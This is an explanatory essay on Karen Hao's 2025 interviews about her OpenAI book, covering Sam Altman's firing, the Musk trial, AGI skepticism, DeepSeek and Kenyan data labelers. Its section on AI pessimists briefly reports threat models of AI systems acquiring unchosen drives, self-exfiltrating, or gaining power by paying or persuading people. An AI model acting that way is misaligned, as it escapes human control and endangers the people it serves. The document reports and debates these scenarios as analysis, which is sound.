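# Karen Hao's 2025 book-tour interviews on "Empire of AI" and OpenAI

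## The book tour and Hao's account of Sam Altman

Karen Hao is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence. On May 20, 2025, Penguin Press published her book *Empire of AI*, a history and critique of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She spent the rest of the year explaining it on radio, television and podcasts and at live events. She repeatedly argued that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cannot be trusted with the company, and that the human-level machine intelligence it wants to build is more a matter of belief than a scientific goal. She also argued that AI companies use labor the way colonial empires did, and that their data centers take water and power from nearby communities.

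Hao has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT, according to the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*, and worked as senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review and as a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Her job at the magazine gave her access to OpenAI. She was the first journalist to profile the company, and in August 2019 she spent three days inside it, as she told PBS in a segment by Rogin and Mufson. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit research lab. By the time she arrived, it had set up a for-profit company inside the nonprofit and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Executives and employees assured her that they were open, collaborative and free of commercial interest. She found them secretive and competitive, and said so in the profile, which came out in 2020.

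OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years, by her account in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025). But the profile also helped her, because many current and former employees had liked it and wanted to talk when she started on the book. Hendrix (2025), who hosted her on the Tech Policy Press podcast, says in *Decolonizing the Future* that she ultimately did 300 interviews with around 260 people, 90 of them from OpenAI, past or present. The book immediately became a New York Times bestseller, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Karen Hao*, and Scientific American listed it among the best nonfiction of 2025 in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Hao also received a TIME100 AI honor.

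A few terms come up in all the interviews. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI with broad human-level ability. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the company's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more data and computing power. Hao calls the industry's version "scale at all costs", and she told several hosts that she objects to this, not to AI in general. She uses "boomers" for people in Silicon Valley who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers" for those who fear it will destroy humanity.

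### The interviews

The tour started before the book was on sale. On May 14 Hao talked with Ed Zitron for 52 minutes on his podcast Better Offline, in the episode *Empires of AI With Karen Hao* (2025). The episode description refers to the "mind-poison" of AGI, so Zitron was not a hostile host. On May 19 Mashable published a written interview by Cecily Mauran, which survives in a repost, Creative Collaboration's *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025). On publication day NPR's *Morning Edition* aired a short edited segment with Hao, which Spokane Public Radio carried as *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'*. The Tech Policy Press podcast followed on May 23.

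Democracy Now!, a left-leaning daily news program, used one interview with Hao several times. It recorded the interview in its studio in May, according to the transcript at The Singju Post (2025). The program aired one part on June 4, as Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI*, and put a much longer conversation on its website the same day. It returned to that conversation in a holiday special on July 4 and ran the interview again on January 1, 2026. PBS broadcast its segment on June 8. MIT Technology Review, her former employer, also interviewed her, as did TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast in September and the investigative radio program *Reveal* in October. She was still making appearances in May 2026, when The Nerve recorded her on stage at Conway Hall in London.

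How much Hao said about Altman depended mostly on the length of the interview. On NPR, she gave a judgment of his character in a few sentences. On PBS, she called OpenAI "a manifestation of Altman". Ali Rogin brought up his firing and return, but neither of them explained either event. The Tech Policy Press conversation was long enough for Hao to discuss why some colleagues adore him and others feel manipulated. She went through the firing and return in order only in the long Democracy Now! interview, so most of what follows comes from there.

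### The case against Altman

In Hao's account, Altman had founded a startup and then run Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches startups, and he was betting on quantum computing, nuclear fusion, self-driving cars and an AI research lab at the same time. The lab was a late entrant. Google already employed much of the best research talent, and Altman could not outspend it. According to Hao, he needed another way to attract researchers and public goodwill, so he made the lab a nonprofit and gave it "a really compelling mission". Her host, Amy Goodman, suggested the word "gimmick", which Hao neither adopted nor disputed.

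Hao's main evidence is a blog post Altman wrote in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. In it he passed on a saying that ranks people who build companies below people who build countries, and puts those who build religions at the top. Hao opens the book with it. On Democracy Now! she gave his comment on the saying as "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company", which sounds like advice. In Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*, she gave a fuller and slightly milder version, in which the most successful founders seek to build religions and a company ends up being the best way to do it. That version makes the remark partly an observation about other founders. The post does show that Altman was thinking early on about belief as a way to organize people, but it doesn't settle whether he believed in the mission himself. Under oath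 in 2026 he gave a different reason for starting OpenAI, that no one person should control AGI. He had a strong incentive to say so, but a founder can sincerely hold a belief and also notice that it helps with hiring.

Hao said in the June 4 broadcast that within about a year and a half, OpenAI's executives concluded that they "had to" scale if they wanted to lead the field. She said "had to" belonged in quotation marks because, in her view, there were other ways to make progress. Scaling needed more capital than a nonprofit could raise, so Altman created a for-profit arm inside the nonprofit. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. Hao gives Altman full credit for the fundraising. On NPR, Tech Policy Press and Democracy Now!, she called him "once-in-a-generation", referring to his fundraising or his storytelling.

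Hao holds the same gift against him. She told NPR that what Altman says to people is "more tightly correlated with what he thinks they need to hear" than with what he believes or with the facts. Boomers told her he was a boomer, and doomers also said he was one of them. The book gives an example from 2022, before OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. Altman privately agreed with the safety staff that the company was investing too little in their research, while he pressed the product staff to keep going. Hao told Hendrix that he has "a loose relationship with the truth", and that people who share his goals find him the best ally imaginable, while people with other goals face a storyteller they can't match.

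An interviewer at Conway Hall asked whether things would be better if Altman were "a bit more of an upright guy". According to The Nerve, Hao replied that she profiles executives partly to bring them down to earth. She said many people think the technology is neutral, and she wanted to show how often rivalry and ego drive the decisions behind it.

### Why the board fired him

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". He returned within a week. Hao told Democracy Now! that the board fired him because boomers and doomers were fighting over the future of OpenAI, and people were no longer sure which side he was on. She said the board leaned doomer and had thought Altman did too, but began to doubt it. She added that board members were finding other inconsistencies, including that Altman himself owned entities OpenAI was supposed to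 own.

Hao's account on the book tour treats Altman's dishonesty as secondary, something that came to light during an ideological fight. In most of the other evidence, and in her own book, the dishonesty comes first. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Hao writes that "the bottom line" was Altman's habit of manipulating and lying to people, sometimes with the help of his co-founder Greg Brockman. Several senior executives had described his behavior to the board as abuse and manipulation.

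Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published a biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, on the same day as Hao's book. She found that the push to remove him came from two of his own executives, the chief technology officer Mira Murati and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and only then from the outside directors. Her newspaper ran an excerpt in advance, and thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz), in *OpenAI #12*, went through its particulars:

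- Altman said that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The director Helen Toner found that it had approved one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without that board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.
- He told Murati that the legal department had cleared another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety review. The head lawyer denied having said so.
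- He told Sutskever that one director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. McCauley had said no such thing.

Mowshowitz concludes that the firing had nothing to do with a safety faction, and that Altman's allies blamed one to discredit the board. He has a stake in this, because he worries about extinction from AI himself and would not want his side blamed for a failed coup. "Nothing to do with" is also too strong. Three of the four items above concern safety reviews, where people who wanted to release quickly would clash with people who wanted to wait. Hagey also described a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board, in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. Still, in each case Altman was accused of saying something false or withholding something. He also faced this complaint before there were any factions arguing about AGI. According to Hagey, senior managers at Loopt, the location-sharing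 startup he ran in his twenties, told its board that he sometimes said things that weren't true.

Toner had given her own account a year before either book. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her comments on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying". She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and she denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted the firing. By her account, the final trigger was that Altman began lying to other directors to get her removed after she co-wrote an October 2023 paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with its rival Anthropic's. Hetzner acknowledged that a reader could attribute her account to resentment.

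### The trial

Two years later, some of the same people repeated the charge under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026, and Musk's lawyers centered their case on Altman's honesty.

Toner testified by video that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and that no single event had decided the matter. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying". McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them, and that others at the company were copying him (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When a lawyer asked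 Murati whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always," according to *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The report also says that Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people.

Several of these witnesses have reasons to think badly of Altman. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he came back, and Musk, Sutskever and Murati all went on to found competing AI companies. The documents are harder to attribute to such motives, because Sutskever wrote his memo while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, and Murati gave Altman written criticism of his leadership in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In her memo, though, Murati criticized chaos and constant changes of direction and did not accuse him of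 lying.

Altman had defenders too. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the firing, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Altman said he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

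OpenAI won on May 18, when the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose or on Altman's truthfulness.

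Together, this evidence makes dishonesty a better explanation of Altman's firing than a war between boomers and doomers. The factions help to explain why his statements about safety reviews mattered so much to those who heard them. But loss of trust comes first in the accounts of two reporters working separately and three of the four directors who voted to fire him, and in a memo from the time. Hao's version on Democracy Now! understated her own reporting and was closer to the story that, according to Mowshowitz, Altman's allies had been telling, in which an anxious board turned on a chief executive for moving too fast.

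### How he came back

Hao said Altman returned because he had made himself "the linchpin" of other people's access to money. She named four pressures. Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI in exchange for its technology, and Altman kept that arrangement running. Employees were waiting for a tender offer, which would let them sell shares for cash while the company was still private, but it had not closed when the board fired him. Some stood to make millions, and Hao said some may already have committed the money to a down payment on a house. Outside investors wanted a return on their money. Competitors saw a weakened company whose staff they could hire away, which made people inside fear that OpenAI would fall apart.

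That last fear seems to have mattered more than her emphasis on money suggests. Sutskever, who had helped start the revolt, signed the letter asking for Altman's reinstatement. He testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, told the jury that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety, according to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms. People seldom testify that they signed for money, so these statements can't rule out that motive. But OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the vast majority of the company had signed, and they probably didn't all have the same reason.

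Hao's four pressures also leave out the board's own conduct. The directors barely explained why they had fired Altman. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, much of their evidence had come from Murati, and they kept quiet largely to protect her. They did not even tell Murati their reasons when they asked her to take over as interim chief executive, and she soon turned against them. Employees were therefore choosing between a leader they knew and an accusation without details, with their savings at stake.

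### Altman's reply

Altman has not answered the book point by point. Shortly before it came out, he posted on X that several books about him and OpenAI were on the way and that the company had taken part in only two, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. He wrote that no book would get everything right, especially when some people are "so intent on twisting things", but that these two authors were trying to. He did not name Hao or point to an error. Hagey, however, had reached much the same view of Altman's honesty as Hao. The reviewer at Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it.

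Hao told Mashable that OpenAI had promised to cooperate and discussed the terms with her for almost six months before suddenly pulling out. She said she had told the company from the start that she would be critical and that it could challenge anything she found. She held back from approaching employees during the talks, and later wondered whether OpenAI had made the offer for that purpose. She guesses that OpenAI withdrew because she had begun emailing staff directly and because it had friendlier books to choose from. OpenAI has not given its own version. Mashable's parent company was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, which the article disclosed. The post brought Hao more calls from journalists.

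OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Altman declined PBS's request for an interview.

People who disagree with Hao about nearly everything else gave this part of her work its warmest reception. One reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI, recommended the book and compiled a long list of its passages on Altman as evidence that he is manipulative and, given how much power he holds, frightening. A commenter replied that the summary's mention of data centers and drinking water had put him off reading the book. Transformer's reviewer called the reporting "exemplary" and the case against Altman more damning than Hagey's, but faulted Hao for dismissing AGI on the grounds that nobody can cleanly define intelligence.

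## AGI as a belief, and the reply from AI safety writers

Hao's doubts about AGI go back to her first interview at OpenAI, in 2019. As she recalled on Better Offline, she asked Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever why anyone should spend so much money on AGI and not on something else, and what they would want it to do. By the time of the book tour she had turned those questions into an argument, which she made most fully on Democracy Now!. It runs roughly like this:

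1. Scientists do not agree on what human intelligence is.
2. So nobody can measure whether a machine has matched it, and there is no blueprint for what such a machine should look like or whom it should serve.
3. There is no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI, so the conviction that it is coming soon is a belief.
4. People who expect utopia and people who expect extinction share this belief, and both groups conclude that they must control the technology themselves.

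Hao calls the result "quasi-religious". She thinks the goal's vagueness suits OpenAI because the company can define AGI in whatever way is convenient. On Masters of Scale, she repeated a joke from inside the company that if you ask 13 employees what AGI is, you get 15 definitions.

Hao also bases the religious comparison on what she saw and heard. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, Bellan (2025) quotes her on interviewing people whose voices shook with the fervor of their belief. In Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, she said these people genuinely think they are on the way to an "AI god" and use vocabulary too specialized for outsiders to follow. She told Hendrix that each company claims that only it can bring people to heaven, and that otherwise everyone might go to hell.

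Hao's best story is about a researcher, a self-described boomer, who told her everything would become perfect once AGI arrived. Hao asked how it would feed people who have no food now. He said he wasn't sure, but it might give the middle class more economic opportunity. She asked how, and he said AGI would create trillions of dollars in value, which could be distributed as cash payments. She asked who would make the payments, and through which institutions. In her telling, his reasoning broke down at that point.

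This is one unnamed man, and a better spokesman might have given a better answer. Hao herself pointed out that Altman's foundation has at least run an experiment with cash payments, though she added that no policy had followed. Still, the question was a fair one for someone who expects AGI to make everything perfect, and he had not thought about who would get the money. Whether AGI is possible is a separate question, and Hao tends to conflate the two.

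### Does AGI need a theory of intelligence?

Shakeel Hashim, who reviewed the book for Transformer in May 2025, disputed the step from the first premise to the third. He wrote that most definitions of AGI rest on its impacts. OpenAI defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and one can check whether a machine does a job well without knowing what intelligence is. He also complained that Hao, after dismissing the technology, never considers how such a system would affect the economy and innovation.

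Hao partly concedes the point about definitions. When her host on Masters of Scale asked whether AGI would arrive during Trump's presidency, she said it depended on the definition, and that under OpenAI's she could imagine significant job losses by then. She expected executives to cut those jobs because they had been sold on the models, not because of what the models could really do. But that is a claim about capability, which anyone can test against the work the models produce.

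OpenAI's definition is still loose, because "most" and "economically valuable" leave the company plenty of room to announce success when it likes. Hao's complaint about a movable target therefore still holds, but her third premise requires the definition to be meaningless, not just loose.

Her second argument for that premise is expert opinion. She told Scientific American that in a 2025 survey, roughly 75 percent of long-standing AI researchers who were independent of industry did not think the field was on the path to AGI. She seems to have meant a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published that March. In it, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That finding is narrower than Hao's version because it concerns only one method, and some of the respondents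 worked for companies. It is also hard to reconcile with her first argument, because people can hardly judge whether a method will produce AGI if the term has no content.

### What the pessimists say for themselves

Hao told Democracy Now! that doomers think human intelligence is entirely computational, so enough data and computing power will eventually recreate it. In their view, humans learn from one another through speech and writing, which is slow and full of misunderstandings, while digital minds could communicate perfectly and would therefore improve much faster. They conclude that, since no species has ever ruled over a superior one, AI would end up ruling humans and might decide to get rid of them. Hao sees holes in this argument and asks whether these beings have bodies, who builds them, and how they get control of the physical world.

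Safety researchers do make the argument about communication. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has often said that copies of a digital model can pool what each one learns far faster than people can by talking. But Hao's summary leaves out the step that matters most to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing it line by line, and training may leave it with drives that nobody chose. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, is about such systems, which people have "grown" and not "crafted". If that's right, a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous whether or not there is any law about superior species. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about bodies by saying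 that a system with internet access could get money and then pay or persuade people to act for it.

The case also doesn't depend on AGI being close, though Hao's third and fourth premises suggest it does. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews for MIT Technology Review, Hao's old magazine, with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. The interviews took place after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should already be working on it. Most of the interviewees had pushed their estimates back slightly over the previous year.

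People who revise their forecasts when a product disappoints are not behaving much like believers in a prophecy. But none of them seems to have become less worried, and a skeptic could say that no evidence would change their conclusion. Mechanize, a startup working to automate jobs, made a similar complaint from the opposite political direction. Its essay, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, begins by objecting that the safety community has no standard argument or single text to respond to.

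Part of the reason is that people in the AI safety community disagree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Hao's two camps are useful for describing OpenAI in 2023 but fit the wider field badly.

Hashim also objects that Hao dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative and a distraction, "as though risks shouldn't be addressed until they're on ...". Hao made a slightly different argument to Scientific American. She said that a tiny possibility on the far horizon should not justify irreversible damage happening now, and she was referring to the possibility of a good outcome. That is a reasonable reply to a company that asks a town to put up with pollution in exchange for a future cure for cancer. It doesn't answer people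 who fear a disaster, because even an unlikely catastrophe can be a good reason to be careful.

In the same interview, Hao was asked whether she feared an AI takeover. She said she did not believe AI would develop its own agency, and that nobody should be trying to build systems that take agency away from people. Russell or Toner would have had follow-up questions, but no public debate between Hao and a safety researcher seems to have come out of the tour, so each side has mostly described the other to its own audience.

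### Do they all want control?

The fourth premise fits some of the people Hao covered closely. OpenAI began as an answer to Google, and former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic because they disagreed with how OpenAI was run. On Analyse Asia, Hao also criticized the doomer-leaning board that fired Altman, saying its members decided the company's direction among themselves without consulting the public, just as the executives did.

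The claim that pessimists want their own side to control AI doesn't hold for them in general. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose anyone building superintelligence, themselves included. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading labs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), which would be odd advice if he wanted his own side in control. Hao could reply that a worldwide ban would need very intrusive enforcement, and that somebody would have to run it. But governments would run it, and voters have at least some control over governments. Government enforcement is closer to what Hao herself asks for than to a private race between labs.

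### Altman before the Senate

Hao also argues that talk of future danger helps the companies. By her account, when Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, senators asked about jobs, the environment and copyright, and he told them the real worry was rogue AI systems escaping from data centers. She said "all the senators" then turned from current regulation to future regulation.

Her summary has a basis in the record. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Such a rule would mainly affect future models. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as those that pose high risks to people. Those rules would have applied to products already on sale. Cheddar's *ChatGPT's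 chief testifies before Congress* reported that later in the hearing Altman proposed having a new agency block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild".

But the senators did not simply follow Altman. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened the questioning by asking him about false answers from existing chatbots, and whether independent labs should publish something like nutrition labels for them. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023), listed the committee's concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. Hao is paraphrasing Altman, and she exaggerates when she says "all the senators".

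Hao notes that Altman returned to the Senate in 2025 and asked for a "light-touch" approach so that the United States could beat China. That suggests he picks his arguments to suit the administration, but it is not evidence about whether the danger he described in 2023 is real. Bengio and Russell, who work at universities and have no chatbot to protect from regulation, were describing the same danger.

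### DeepSeek, AlphaFold and a Māori speech model

If AGI is only a belief, the companies need another reason to build such enormous models, and Hao says they don't have one. She told Bellan that OpenAI could have developed better algorithms that use less data and computing power. Instead, it chose the "intellectually cheap" route of pumping more data and computers into existing techniques, because that was faster and it saw AGI as a winner-takes-all race.

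Hao cites DeepSeek as proof. The Chinese company's model upset stock markets in January 2025. She told Democracy Now! that under American restrictions on chip exports, DeepSeek had matched American models with a hundredth of the computing power and less energy and data. She said training cost about $6 million, compared with hundreds of millions or more at OpenAI. Democracy Now! aired the interview again for the July 2026 holiday, under the title *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, and left the claim unchanged, including the words "earlier this year".

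The $6 million covers only the final training run of DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek-V3. In its technical report, the company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and said this excluded the research and experiments that led up to the run. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. Hao was comparing the cost of one DeepSeek run with much looser estimates of what OpenAI spends.

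Meta is a better comparison because it published its numbers. Its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours on similar chips, so DeepSeek used roughly an eleventh of the computing time. That saving is impressive, but it is one order of magnitude, not the two Hao mentioned. The models trained on nearly the same amount of data, with 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) for DeepSeek and about 15 trillion for Meta.

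DeepSeek's V3 model supports Hao's claim that better engineering can replace a good deal of hardware. It can't show that scale is unnecessary, because V3 is a giant general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, trained on a vast amount of text. A lab that learns DeepSeek's techniques can use them to save power, or it can keep its data centers full and train a bigger model.

AlphaFold is a much better example of what Hao wants. Google DeepMind trained it to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Hao likes that it used relatively few chips and none of the toxic material that companies scrape from the internet. But AlphaFold could learn from so little because laboratories had spent about fifty years working out protein structures by experiment and putting them in a public database. Few problems have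 a database like that. Hao also acknowledged to Hendrix that DeepMind was already pursuing AGI when it built AlphaFold, though in her view it was not yet racing.

Her other example is Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in New Zealand. It wanted to transcribe its archival recordings of elders speaking Māori for learners, but too few people spoke the language well enough to do the work. The station first asked the community whether it wanted an AI tool. After people agreed, the station explained how it would use and guard their recordings, and in a few days it collected a couple of hundred hours of speech, enough to train a working speech recognition model.

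Hao finds it "crazy" how little data Te Hiku's project took compared with what Silicon Valley uses. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a model that transcribes one language has far less to learn than one that answers questions about anything. But the project shows that developers can ask for consent and still finish their work. Hao still held this view in August 2026, when she told Mahale, in *How the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction*, that the only way to develop "decolonial" AI systems is to be local.

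### The results of 2026

Hao gave most of these interviews in 2025, and her case against large models has since become harder to make. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check. The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI showed in the same release that randomness doesn't help computers with very little memory.

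The kind of AI that did this matters, because a system trained only for mathematics would fit Hao's program quite well. In at least one case from the same autumn, it was a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind proved part of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory with a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by a mathematician (Radar Digital, December 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*). Google DeepMind had also moved away from specialized systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It used two of them to reach silver-medal standard in 2024, then reached gold a year later with a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language.

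Progress in the underlying models has sped up as well. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published its own record of this loss, measured on the company's code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under the standard scaling laws, progress should have slowed, because each further improvement takes more computing power than the last. Better methods may therefore account for much of the acceleration, which would lend some support to Hao, who has asked for better methods. But OpenAI found them while it was still building ever larger systems.

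These results refute the claim that there is no scientific evidence for AGI, at least in the strong form Hao gave it. On Democracy Now!, she described ChatGPT as software that finds patterns in English and uses them to construct new sentences, but listeners can no longer learn much from that description about what such models can do. Small curated models may be useful for proteins or for Māori, but they have not matched the large ones at this kind of work.

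Much of Hao's argument doesn't depend on any of that. We can't learn from a proof when AGI will arrive, how to define it more precisely, or whether a lab could have found the proof with a tenth of the electricity. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, while nobody can check a plan for feeding the hungry that way.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position close to this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the idea that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and they expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organizations than on the models. Hao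 could accept nearly all of this and keep her objections to how the companies behave, but she would have to drop the claim that their technical ambitions are a matter of faith.

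## AI colonialism, Kenyan data workers and jobs

Hao was criticizing how AI companies behave before she became interested in Altman. She told The Intercept in early 2026 that she had set out to write about the parallels between the AI industry and colonialism, and chose OpenAI because its decisions had shaped what the public now thinks of as AI. She began noticing the parallels in 2019. She told Hendrix that facial recognition companies were going to South Africa at the time to collect images of Black faces, because critics had complained that their products worked less well on dark skin. She kept finding companies from rich countries that went to poorer ones for cheap labor or poorly protected data, and wrote about this in a series called "AI Colonialism" for MIT Technology Review.

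By the time of the book tour, she had settled on four traits that AI companies share with empires:

- They take resources that aren't theirs, such as books, artwork and the photos people once put on Flickr.
- They pay little or nothing for labor they can't do without.
- They control knowledge, because they employ or fund most AI researchers.
- They tell a story in which a good empire must expand before an evil one wins.

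The comparison with colonialism is weakest for data. A colonial power that seized land left the owners without it, while a photographer still has her picture after a company copies it. She does have a real grievance, because she loses control over how others use the picture and perhaps some income if the company's model produces substitutes. The Intercept's host disclosed that the outlet is a party to a lawsuit against OpenAI over training data.

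Hao told Analyse Asia that people most underestimate the control of knowledge. She asked listeners to imagine that the fossil fuel industry paid most climate scientists. She said policymakers who want to check an AI company's claims struggle to find an expert without financial ties to the AI industry. There is evidence that companies suppress unwelcome work. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. On The Intercept, Hao went further, saying that "any research" revealing inconvenient truths is actively censored. That is too strong, because people in the industry do publish unflattering results.

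Hao compares the AI industry's story of good and evil to the claims of European empires. The British claimed to be better than the Dutch, and the French better than the British, while all of them said they were civilizing the people they ruled. OpenAI first described Google as the evil empire, and Silicon Valley now mostly describes China that way. This is why she thinks the profit motive alone can't explain the industry, and she told The Intercept that colonialism is "the fusion of capital and ideology".

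Hao's closest historical parallel is the British East India Company, a private trading firm that gained economic and then political power in India, with the crown's backing, until it ruled much of the subcontinent. She told Hendrix that Silicon Valley and the American government are now using each other in the same way. The East India Company conquered Bengal with its own army, but Hao doesn't accuse AI companies of anything comparable. In a passage that Amy Goodman read on Democracy Now!, Hao writes that they "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality".

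### The Kenyan workers

Hao's main evidence on labor comes from Nairobi, where she spent a week interviewing people who had worked on a safety filter for OpenAI. She first reported their story in *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal podcast episode. OpenAI had trained its models on text from the internet, including the worst of it, and wanted to sell them to the public. Earlier chatbots from other companies had produced offensive text: Microsoft took Tay offline in 2016, days after launch, because it was producing hateful messages, and Meta's BlenderBot 3 made racist remarks soon after its release in 2022.

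Its solution was a second AI system that would check text before users saw it. Such a system learns from examples that people have sorted into categories. OpenAI's researchers described theirs in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which lists sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment among the things the system detects. Some examples came from the internet, and OpenAI prompted its own models to write others so that the filter would be trained on a wide range of horrible text. Workers had to read each passage closely enough to decide, for instance, whether it was sexual, whether it described abuse and whether the abuse involved a child.

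OpenAI hired these workers through Sama, a San Francisco company with employees in Kenya, Uganda and India. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the arrangement from payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, and the work began in November 2021. Sama divided around three dozen people into teams to label passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Workers said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some over 1,000 words long, but Sama said the target was 70.

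All four of Perrigo's sources said the work had scarred them mentally, and Hao's sources told her similar things. Alex Kairu, who read violent texts, had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him until he fell asleep. Mophat Okinyi worked on the sexual content team and became afraid to be close to his young stepdaughter, because she reminded him of what he had read. He didn't tell his wife what the job was. She eventually left with the girl and told him he was no longer the man she had married. Okinyi said he was proud of having made ChatGPT safer but wondered whether what he got in return had been worth it. The safeguards worked best in English, so Kairu would have had less protection if he had used ChatGPT in Swahili.

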